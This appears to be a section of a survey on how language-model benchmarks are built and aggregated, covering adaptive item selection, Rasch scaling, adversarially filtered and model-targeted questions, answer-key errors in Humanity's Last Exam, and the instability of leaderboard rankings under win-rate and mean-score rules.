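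Wang and colleagues first tested the search on the reference models. In 29 of 36 cases, the finished scale predicted an average pass rate between 40% and 60% on a model's own new items. The exceptions included one model with a predicted average of 83% on harmful requests and another with 35% on constrained instructions. Stronger models got harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items.

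They then tested five models from families that were not among the reference models. For models within the reference range, the adaptive estimate differed from the estimate based on every item in the category by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 logits, which is enough to reverse close rankings. On constrained instructions, the adaptive estimates were 0.50 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and 0.06 for granite-4.1-8b, but the full-set estimates were 0.37 and 0.56. The full-set figure probably understates Phi-4-reasoning-plus's ability, because a length limit cut off 48.5% of its answers.

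The differences are larger than expected from the number of attempts. Under the Rasch model, 20 well-matched items with 40 attempts each should give a standard error of about 0.07. A likely explanation is that 40 attempts at one item don't provide 40 independent pieces of evidence, since any quirk of that item affects all of them.

Seven of the 20 combinations of model and category fell outside the reference range, and Wang and colleagues report the results of adding new items for six of them. Agreement between the adaptive test and the full set improved most clearly for Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests, where the reference models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon's estimate was originally 4.91 on the adaptive test and 3.60 on the full set. Adding new items changed these to 3.12 and 3.28. For phi-4, the two estimates remained about half a logit apart.

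The rule for starting a search can also fail to trigger one when a model needs it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 3.13 for resisting wrong answers on the full set, above the strongest reference model's 2.18. Its adaptive estimate was 1.78, which would not have triggered a search on its own.

### Searching for hard questions instead

An adaptive test can also look for a model's weaknesses. *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) uses benchmarks made of templates, each of which can produce any number of similar questions with new names and numbers. It searches for templates that a model reliably fails, rather than estimating the model's overall ability.

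QuickScope keeps a range of plausible error rates for each template it has tried. It divides its effort among the template that looks hardest, others that might turn out to be harder, and new ones. In one version, the tool certifies a template as hard and moves on once even the low end of the template's range passes a threshold, such as a 90% error rate. This helps it avoid certifying templates that look hard only because the model was unlucky on the first few questions.

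Lundy and colleagues tested a small OpenAI model on 20,000 questions selected with QuickScope and 20,000 selected with uniform sampling, then retested it on the templates that each method had ranked hardest. On two of the three benchmarks, the model failed QuickScope's top ten templates more than 99% of the time, compared with an average of less than 98% for uniform sampling's top ten. The difference is small because these benchmarks contain many templates that the model nearly always fails.

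Changing the definition of "hard" made a bigger difference. On DyVal, a benchmark of generated reasoning problems, a search for the highest error rate found mostly problems with long chains of steps. When the search gave more weight to failures on simple problems, it found mostly short chains, and the two lists of 100 templates shared only six. The second list is probably more useful to a developer, since nobody would expect a small model to solve problems with the longest chains.

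Here, p(1 − p) instead affects how many attempts a tester needs to estimate one template's error rate. The tester needs the most attempts when the rate is near 50%, where results vary most, and far fewer when it is near 0% or 100%. QuickScope therefore concentrates on the kind of item that DBE avoids. Lundy and colleagues say that aiming for a particular pass rate would require different statistical tools.

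| Method | What it adapts | Data it needs first | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Benchmarking | Which existing questions a model gets | Results from many models (102 in the study) | 50 questions ranked models slightly better than accuracy on full benchmarks |
| Amortised evaluation | Which existing or newly written questions a model gets | Results from many models (172 in the study) to train the predictor | 53% fewer questions on average, in simulations |
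| DBE | Which items a model gets, with new ones if it is out of range | Up to 40 answers per item from each of nine models | About 50 items at most, from banks of 183 to 416 |
| QuickScope | How often a model attempts each template | Question templates, but no earlier results | More reliably hard templates from the same number of questions |

### Can one number describe a model's ability?

The Rasch model assumes that if one question is harder than another for one model, it is harder for every model. Real models have different strengths, so a single ability score can hide important differences. Hofmann and colleagues found an example when they tried one ability scale across all six benchmarks. The model Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, but its estimated ability rose because the scale gave most weight to the truthfulness questions that followed the general trend. They went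 back to a separate scale for each benchmark.

Truong and colleagues give more support to the idea that a model has a single ability. One number per model predicted held-out answers with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a separate ability on each dataset. But they found that much of the predictive power came from knowing which questions were hard, so a good score is weak evidence that a model has only one ability. The Amber case also shows that a scale can predict most answers well and still get the direction of change wrong on one benchmark.

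Separate scales don't fully solve the problem, since a model might refuse requests about weapons more reliably than requests for private information. Wang and colleagues checked for poor fit by removing one reference model at a time. The order of the items hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and no removed model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.082 logits. But the typical shift in an item's difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance would produce under the Rasch model, and a few items moved by more than 10 logits.

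They reply that a mixture of abilities is one possible cause but that their data can't establish it. They also tried more complex models, with extra numbers for each item or several abilities per model. These mostly fitted the known results better, but in three of the four categories the Rasch model best predicted results left out of the fitting. With only nine reference models, that is a good reason to prefer the simpler model, though it doesn't show that the model's assumption is true.

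*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared versions of two benchmarks in several languages and found that the order of difficulty largely held, especially for science questions, but discrimination was much less stable. Fluid Benchmarking relies on both, so it would probably need refitting for each language.

A more practical weakness is the choice of reference models. Removing one of the nine leaves the other eight in place, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this can't show what would happen with a different set. Falcon-H1R-7B has only 7 billion parameters, yet it was outside the reference range in all four categories. The leading models of late 2026 would probably be further outside the range in at least some of them.

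New items can extend the scale, but their difficulty still has to be estimated from the reference models' answers. A harmful-request item that Falcon passes half the time has a difficulty of about 3.6. In 40 attempts, the strongest reference model should pass it roughly three times (about 7%) and the weakest once at most (about 1%). The calibration then depends on the kind of uninformative result that DBE was designed to avoid. Adding stronger reference models would help but would require collecting more answers. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular refitting for a similar reason. Their method gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the original models could answer, so it can't distinguish between those questions when a stronger model arrives.

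The scale depends on more than the reference models. In three of DBE's categories, one language model helps to write the items and another marks the answers. Wang and colleagues argue that a biased marker would shift the whole category by a constant and leave the ranking unchanged, but this holds only if the marker is equally harsh on every model. Adversarial filtering has a related weakness because it depends on which items are easy for one chosen model.

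None of this produces an overall ranking. Wang and colleagues leave combining the categories to future work, citing the trouble Hofmann and colleagues had with a single scale. They point out that their results don't depend on such a combination. Of the five new models, Falcon was best at refusing harmful requests and worst at answering harmless ones, so its overall rank would depend on how the categories were weighted.

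## Whether questions chosen to defeat a model compare models fairly

Suppose that models A and B each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and that their errors are independent, so B is no more likely to miss the questions A missed than any others. A test maker who wants a harder test keeps only the 100 questions that A missed. On the new test, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, even though the two models are equally able.

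On the full test, A and B tie because each gets about 90 questions right that the other gets wrong. The harder test includes all the questions that only B gets right, but none that only A gets right. Even a much weaker model that gets 60% of the full test right, again with independent errors, would score about 60% on the harder test and beat A.

Real models share many errors, partly because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose every model misses the same 50 of the 1,000 questions and another 50 at random. Every model still scores 90% on the full test. Of the 100 questions that A missed, B now misses the 50 hard ones and two or three others, so B scores about 47% and A scores 0. If A and B made exactly the same errors, B would also score 0.

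Using several target models narrows the gap further. If the test maker keeps only the questions that both A and a third model, C, missed, about 53 remain and B scores about 5%, because nearly all the questions that were hard only for A are gone. This works only because some questions are hard for everyone. If the models' errors were fully independent, A and C would both miss about 10 questions, and B would still get about nine of them right.

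### Filtering an existing test

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in real models. They used adversarial filtering, which removes items that are easy for a chosen model from an existing dataset. HellaSwag, one of the tests in HELM, was built with a similar process.

The version that Phang and colleagues studied, AFLite, first trains the chosen model, called the adversary, on a small part of the training data. The adversary then turns every example into a list of numbers. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on those numbers, each using a different random part of the training examples. Each classifier predicts the labels of the other training examples and of all the test examples. If enough classifiers get a test example right, AFLite removes it as too easy. It also removes the most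 predictable training examples, trains new classifiers on what is left, and repeats until it finds few easy examples. With most adversaries, the first pass removed more than half of the test examples.

Phang and colleagues used each of 18 models, with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, as an adversary to filter four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers then tested all 18 models on every filtered dataset, using newly trained copies that had played no part in the filtering.

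Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. On the common-sense tests, most models stayed far above chance.

Unlike the other models, the weakest ones did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. This may be because weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak adversary leaves in the examples where those shortcuts fail, while a strong adversary solves these examples and so removes them.

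The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, most of all on MNLI and SNLI with strong adversaries. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Almost every model also fell in the ranking, typically by several places, when the adversary was a copy of the same pretrained model. The rest were the weakest models, which kept their places because they were already at the bottom.

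Phang and colleagues also offer a less damaging explanation for the unstable order. When models all score close to guessing, chance can easily reorder them. With strong adversaries, scores on the inference tests converged to between 35% and 45%, leaving an average of about 0.6 points between neighbouring models. If 1,000 questions remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could account for much of the reshuffling. It doesn't explain the penalty on the adversary well, though, because chance should have moved some models up.

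The filter also kept disproportionately many questions on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test example, and the stored answer was the label that at least three of them chose. The stronger the adversary, the less these people agreed about the examples that the filter kept. They agreed strongly about the examples it removed in the first pass, whichever adversary it used.

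A disputed example may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which was most common. They suggest collecting more labels for these examples and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide. Filtering with several different adversaries might reduce the penalty on each adversary and make rankings more stable. But it would take far more resources, and it wouldn't remove the surplus of disputed examples, which appeared with every adversary.

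### Questions that people wrote against a model

In a smaller experiment, Phang and colleagues used questions that people had written to fool a live model. They trained models only on ordinary examples, then tested them on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, the dataset from *Beat the AI*. About half the models did no better than guessing on ANLI's first round, which people had written to fool BERT. On the later rounds, written to fool RoBERTa, only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better than guessing.

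RoBERTa itself scored well below chance on those rounds. A model that merely found the questions too hard would score about 33%, so the lower score suggests that the test consists of RoBERTa's own mistakes. Results on AdversarialQA were less extreme. Almost every model had an F1 above 20, but questions written against stronger models were again harder for every model, and seemed slightly harder still for the model they targeted.

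The penalty was much smaller than in the example of A and B with independent errors. In that example, a model that was not the target would keep its ordinary accuracy, but nearly all the models did far worse on ANLI than on ordinary inference tests, so much of the difficulty was shared. Only two of the target models, BERT and RoBERTa, were among those tested, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the size of the penalty. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the target's score.

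### Abilities that disappear from the test

Bowman and Dahl (2021) make a broader objection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argue that choosing questions because a model fails them can leave out abilities the test should cover, and they give Dynabench as a leading example of this approach. (Bowman also co-wrote the filtering study.) Suppose a reading test includes 200 questions about negation and the target model gets them all right. Filtering removes all 200, so a new model that ignores the word "not" loses no points for it.

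When questions are chosen to defeat one model, another model can outscore it by making different errors, even if it makes just as many, because the test has no questions that would reveal them. This gives developers an incentive to build models that are different without being better. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by training a model only on text that the targeted model had never seen, so that the two models' mistakes would overlap less.

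They would rather improve ordinary tests, with questions that cover the whole task, more reliable labels and enough questions to detect small differences. Nearly perfect models require many more questions. Detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%. They also want clearer treatment of questions with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich.

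Kiela and colleagues addressed much of this objection in their Dynabench paper, published the same year. They accept that questions may depend too heavily on the target, and they recommend using several targets with different designs, each trained from several random starting points. They take the lack of dramatic differences between models' results on ANLI as a sign that the problem was not yet serious. They admit that no group of targets can account for models that don't exist yet, but assume for now that a varied group of good current models is close enough.

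As the example of A and B shows, that assumption holds when current and future models find the same questions hard. It doesn't help with abilities that all the targets already have, for which Kiela and colleagues rely on their advice to keep using old rounds and good fixed tests. That advice is reasonable for a developer who looks at all the results, but a leaderboard based only on the latest round would still have the defect that Bowman and Dahl describe.

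Bowman and Dahl also see a use for adversarial testing. They propose occasional competitions in which people attack several models and organisers compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each one gets wrong. Because people target every model, none has the advantage that B had over A.

### Choosing the wording

A test maker can also favour one model by rewording the questions. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, edited 285 MMLU questions to lower one model's score without affecting other models' scores. Their programs included BAE, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which changes single characters. Both left the answer options unchanged and used the target model's probabilities to find edits that worked.

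These edits can change how models rank. Before the attack, Qwen2-7B scored 74%, Llama-3.1-8B 69% and Mistral-7B 59%. When DeepWordBug's edits targeted Qwen, Qwen's score fell to 59% and Llama's only to 64%. Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a rule that favoured edits on which the target failed and the other models succeeded. With this rule, the BAE attack lowered Qwen's score to 47%, below Mistral's 51%. Under a similar attack, Qwen2-7B scored 58% and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B scored 62%.

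The last of those gaps is only about 11 questions, and all the models were small (1 billion to 11 billion parameters). The edits were not always harmless, since the program sometimes put odd words into technical questions, and it changed the label "Answer:" to "note". But Qwen2-7B's drops of 15 to 27 points are too large to be due to chance. The added rule produces the same bias as keeping only A's errors, because it chooses wordings according to which model fails on them.

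Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained a separate language model to paraphrase questions, using only the other models' answers to judge its paraphrases. The paraphrased questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81% to 71%, but it stayed in first place. When they tried to raise Qwen's score instead, it rose by 5 points, while Llama's fell by 16.

The people who write a benchmark's questions can bias it against a particular model, and they may do so without meaning to if they keep revising a question until that model fails. An outsider can't do this to a benchmark whose wording is fixed.

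### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of the time with questions selected because models had failed them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult academic questions with short answers that a computer could check. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the final set of 2,500 public questions. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

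Contributors first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other OpenAI models if the question had no image. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. People with graduate degrees then reviewed these questions and helped to improve them. The organisers and selected reviewers chose the final set. The organisers also kept a private set to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public one.

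In January 2026 *Nature* published a version of the paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

The original results allow a rough check for bias against the targets. These are the scores on the questions without images:

| Model | Used to select questions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
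| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

The targets scored above zero partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against treating small changes near zero as progress. Grok 2, which was not a target, scored lower than three of the targets, so non-target models had no large general advantage. Using up to six targets probably helped limit any advantage, as in the example with A and C.

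The strongest evidence of a remaining bias is o3-mini's lead over o1, but that lead was mainly in mathematics (18.6% to 7.4%) and physics, and o3-mini did worse than o1 in the humanities (5.2% to 8.8%). This looks more like a difference in ability than a general penalty on o1, although it could be some of both.

The models that the questions were chosen to defeat soon became obsolete, so bias against them matters less. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the text-only questions, according to *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now. A more lasting problem is that a model can also fail a question because the answer key is wrong.

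### Wrong answers in the exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent and independent experts compared the stored answers with published research (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of checked questions.

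Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. After releasing the exam, they invited the public to report errors, hired students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that models could easily answer with a web search. They estimate from an audit of 200 questions that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set's answers.

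They also reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted every question on which a single reviewer objected. They argue that these questions need several reviewers and a reply from the author, because one reviewer may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. Some answers also come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check in the literature.

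The case for several reviewers is good, and it probably explains part of the gap between the two audits. The point about unpublished experiments is a weaker defence, since a benchmark is hard to trust if other experts can't confirm its answers. Even 18% is a high rate for a test meant to measure expert knowledge. Phan and colleagues plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, which will correct questions and add new ones.

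Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question, and the arithmetic supports this. If a stored answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so nearly every such question passes. Fewer than 19% of all attempts passed. If 3% of the attempts had wrong stored answers and all of these passed, they would make up about 16% of the questions that reached human reviewers, more than five times their original share.

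The 3% is only an illustration, and reviewers will have removed some of the errors. Measuring the real effect would require also auditing the questions that models answered correctly. Short reviews and obscure topics would have let errors through even without selection by failure. But Phang and colleagues saw agreement among annotators fall when they filtered the same datasets with stronger models, which neither cause can explain. Selection by failure very likely raised the share of faulty questions in the exam, but we don't know by how much.

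Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba tried to repair the whole exam with the help of experts and several leading models. They approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected only the notation or the written explanation, and many of the uncertain questions were too hard to verify, so the 1,832 questions that were revised or marked uncertain did not all have wrong answers.

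Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept a draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips introduce tiny differences in the calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original answer.

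They then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The table gives the scores they list for seven of the models. Its last two columns cover only questions where they had changed the question or its answer.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
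| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Repairing the faulty questions raised all seven models' scores on the whole exam by 8 to 12 points but did not change their ranking, except to separate two models that had tied. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

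The low original scores on the changed questions partly reflect how Zhai and colleagues found the errors. They compared the stored answers with answers from leading models, so they were more likely to notice a wrong answer if the models' answers differed from it. They could easily have missed an error that the models shared with the question's author, and a model that repeats such an error is still marked correct.

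## Whether many measurements can be combined into one ranking

Testers who give models the same questions and mark the answers in the same way can still disagree about which model is best if they combine the results differently. GLUE ranked models by their mean score over all its tasks. HELM used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over scenarios. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that HELM's makers chose win rates because its scenarios used different metrics. Averaging a percentage of right answers with a word-overlap score gives a number that doesn't mean much, but it is easy to see which of two models did better on each metric.

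### Losing first place without getting worse

Suppose four models finish in the order A, B, C, D on two scenarios and B, C, D, A on a third. If a leaderboard lists only A and B, A wins on two of the three scenarios, so its mean win rate is 0.667 and B's is 0.333. If it lists all four, A beats every other model on each of the first two scenarios and none on the third, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.667. B beats two of the other three models on each of the first two scenarios and all three on the third, so its mean win rate is (0.667 + 0.667 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.778. Adding C and D to the leaderboard therefore moves B ahead of A, even though A and B perform exactly as before.

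B gains because C and D finish just behind it on all three scenarios, while A loses to both on the third. C and D might well be smaller versions of B, since companies often release a model in several sizes.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that including or leaving out one model could change the order of others in HELM's ranking. Among 37 models, the top two, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a smaller model. They point out that a company could push its model to the top by entering many near-copies of it, each with one extra mistake per scenario. They didn't expect anyone to do this deliberately, but releasing a model in several sizes, as companies ordinarily do, has a similar effect.

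The added model doesn't have to be related to one already in the ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by their average place for accuracy, speed and brevity. If there are no ties, this gives the same order as the mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude 3 Opus lost a place for speed. They found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

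Some scores that count wins give a more stable ranking when models are added. The main score in *HUMAINE* is the expected number of points a model would earn from one match against each of the other 26, so it still depends on which models are included. But the underlying statistical model gives the more skilled of two language models a better chance against any opponent. Within one group of voters, adding a language model of known skill can therefore change the others' points but not their order.

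### Changing the scenarios

Perlitz and colleagues also tested how much HELM's ranking depended on its 16 core scenarios. They recomputed the ranking 1,000 times, each time using 16 scenarios drawn at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed. The two leading models changed places in 22% of the draws. This is a severe test, because a typical draw leaves out five or six scenarios and counts others more than once. It also assumes that other scenarios would have been just as valid. HELM's designers might dispute that, but they relied on one conference's subject list, and a different conference's list would have led to different scenarios.

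The number of questions mattered much less. With a tenth of the questions in each scenario, the models finished in nearly the same order.

Even the way testers group datasets can change which model ranks higher. If one model wins on the first two of four datasets and another wins on the last two, they tie. If the testers combine the first two datasets into one scenario and leave the others separate, the second model wins by two scenarios to one. HELM grouped 40 datasets into 16 scenarios, partly to avoid counting the same skill several times. Yet Perlitz and colleagues found that datasets in the same scenario ranked models no more alike than datasets in different scenarios. When they counted each dataset separately, the leading models changed places in only 14% of draws.

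Missing results can distort an average too. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6. If the third result is missing, the model averages 0.9 and ranks above one that gets 0.8 every time.

### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule can't remove all these problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating each scenario as a voter and each model as a candidate. With at least three of each, no rule that uses only the order of the models on each scenario can do all of the following:

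- produce a ranking whatever orders the scenarios give
- put A above B if every scenario puts A above B
- keep any single scenario from dictating the whole ranking
- decide between A and B only by how the scenarios order those two, regardless of other models

The mean win rate fails only the last of these. Majority voting, which puts A above B if A wins on more scenarios, satisfies the last but doesn't always produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* gives an example from MMLU's formal logic questions, with three metrics as the voters:

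| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time per answer | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever model a leaderboard puts first, another model beats it on two of the three metrics.

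### What a common scale assumes

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to mean scores, because they use the size of each score as well as the order. Suppose A scores 80, 80 and 64 on the three scenarios and B scores 75, 75 and 70. A's mean is 74.7 and B's is 73.3, so A ranks above B whether or not C and D are on the list.

But a mean score assumes that a point is worth the same on every scenario. If the third scenario used a metric that spread the models further apart, A might score 40 there while B still scored 70. The order on each scenario would stay the same, but B would now lead on average, by 73.3 to 66.7. DeBERTa's lead over people on SuperGLUE similarly depended on a single task. Zhang and Hardt add that even when the scales match, points may be easier to gain on one scenario than another, so the average rewards developers for working on the easier one.

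The research organisation Epoch AI uses a more elaborate common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines a model's results on whatever benchmarks are available, giving more weight to those that are most informative about a broad underlying ability. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

How much such an index leaves out depends on what the user wants to know. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 AI agent systems. A single factor accounted for 67.1% of the variation in their scores across benchmarks but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Chance probably explains part of the difference, because results on single tasks are noisier. Even so, someone who needs an agent for one particular job could learn much less from an overall index than someone who wants to know which agents are generally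 good.

### Why HELM changed its rule

In 2025 the HELM Capabilities leaderboard ranked models by mean score instead of mean win rate. According to Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, its makers said that a model's win rate depended on which other models were included, and that small differences in scores had too much influence. For example, if 20 models all score between 80% and 81% on one of ten scenarios, the lowest can go from last to first there by gaining just over one percentage point. This raises its mean win rate by 10 percentage points, but its mean score by only about 0.1.

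The HELM Arabic leaderboard from Stanford CRFM also uses mean scores, though the choice of rule probably made little difference to first place. Arabic.AI's LLM-X had the highest score on six of the seven benchmarks at launch. (Arabic.AI also collaborated on the leaderboard.)

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues see a drawback in moving away from win rates, which are harder to rig. They calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a dataset gives the model a perfect score on it and leaves its other scores unchanged. The table shows the result for the median model.

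| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under the mean score, a perfect result on a few very hard subjects can make up for small deficits on many others, whereas under the mean win rate, a model gains nothing more on a subject once it ranks first, however large its lead. On MMLU, two models besides the leader could reach first place by mean score after training on five subjects or fewer, but none could do so by mean win rate.

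The paper also proves that, under win rates, finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is computationally hard in general. This offers little protection in practice, since standard software solved the problem for both benchmarks.

These calculations cover only one kind of cheating. Entering near-copies of a model can raise its win rate but doesn't affect its mean score. Organisers can limit near-copies by listing one model per family, but they usually can't see what a developer trained on. This is a reasonable argument for using win rates with a carefully chosen list of models. Even when nobody cheats, though, a leaderboard has to add new models, and each addition can change how win rates rank the old ones. HELM's change seems right for a set of capability tests with similar scoring. It would be harder to defend for the original HELM, where the results included times in seconds, probabilities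 and toxicity rates.

### Variety and stability

Zhang and Hardt argue that benchmarks face a trade-off under either rule: the more varied the scenarios, the less stable the total. To measure variety, which they call diversity, they add up each model's places over all the scenarios. With *n* scenarios and *m* models, and *S* as the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average,

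diversity = 1 − 12*S* ÷ (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

If two scenarios put three models in the same order, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, *S* is 8 and diversity is 0. If the orders are opposite, all the totals are 4, *S* is 0 and diversity is 1.

Their other measure, sensitivity, is the largest change they could make to the ranking by altering something that shouldn't affect it. For win rates, they searched for the set of lower-ranked models that would most change the order of the top fifth. For mean scores, they replaced some of a scenario's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on that scenario towards the score for guessing, which shrinks the gaps between models and in effect gives the scenario less weight, but it shouldn't change the models' order on that scenario.

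One study tested seven benchmarks that use mean scores, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, and 11 that use win rates, including three versions of HELM. It measured sensitivity as the share of model pairs that changed order. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation between diversity and sensitivity of 0.96 for mean scores and 0.61 for win rates. The worst change reversed 12% of pairs on SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82. One of the 100 models on that leaderboard moved 85 places.

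These are worst cases, in which random answers could replace up to 99% of a scenario's real ones. That almost deletes the scenario, and many people would not call it an irrelevant change. When at least half the real answers had to be kept, the worst change on the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed the order of 13% of pairs, though one model still moved about 45 places. The fitted lines also include two artificial benchmarks, one with the same scenario copied 100 times and one with random scores, which probably make the pattern look neater.

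Part of the result is simple arithmetic, since if every scenario ranks the models in the same order, changing the weights cannot change the overall ranking. The experiments also show that widely used benchmarks are fragile enough for this to matter. This is uncomfortable for holistic evaluation, because a total is most stable when the scenarios largely repeat one another, and then a single scenario would do almost as well. If the scenarios measure different things, the total depends heavily on weights that nobody has a strong reason to choose. Giving every model equal preparation should help with mean scores, since Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that it made benchmarks agree more.

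### When metrics agree enough

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed a set of voting rules as alternatives to the mean score. *Beyond Arrow* instead questions whether the conditions of Arrow's theorem fit benchmarks. The theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics are related, so some combinations may never occur.

Majority voting gives a proper ranking if the number of metrics is odd and testers can arrange the models along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, one such line runs from a newer GPT-4 through an older GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

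Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues checked for this pattern and two others in 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from HELM's MMLU results. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held for all 57 subjects. The patterns guarantee a ranking but aren't necessary for one. When each subject was considered separately, majority voting produced a ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random orders.

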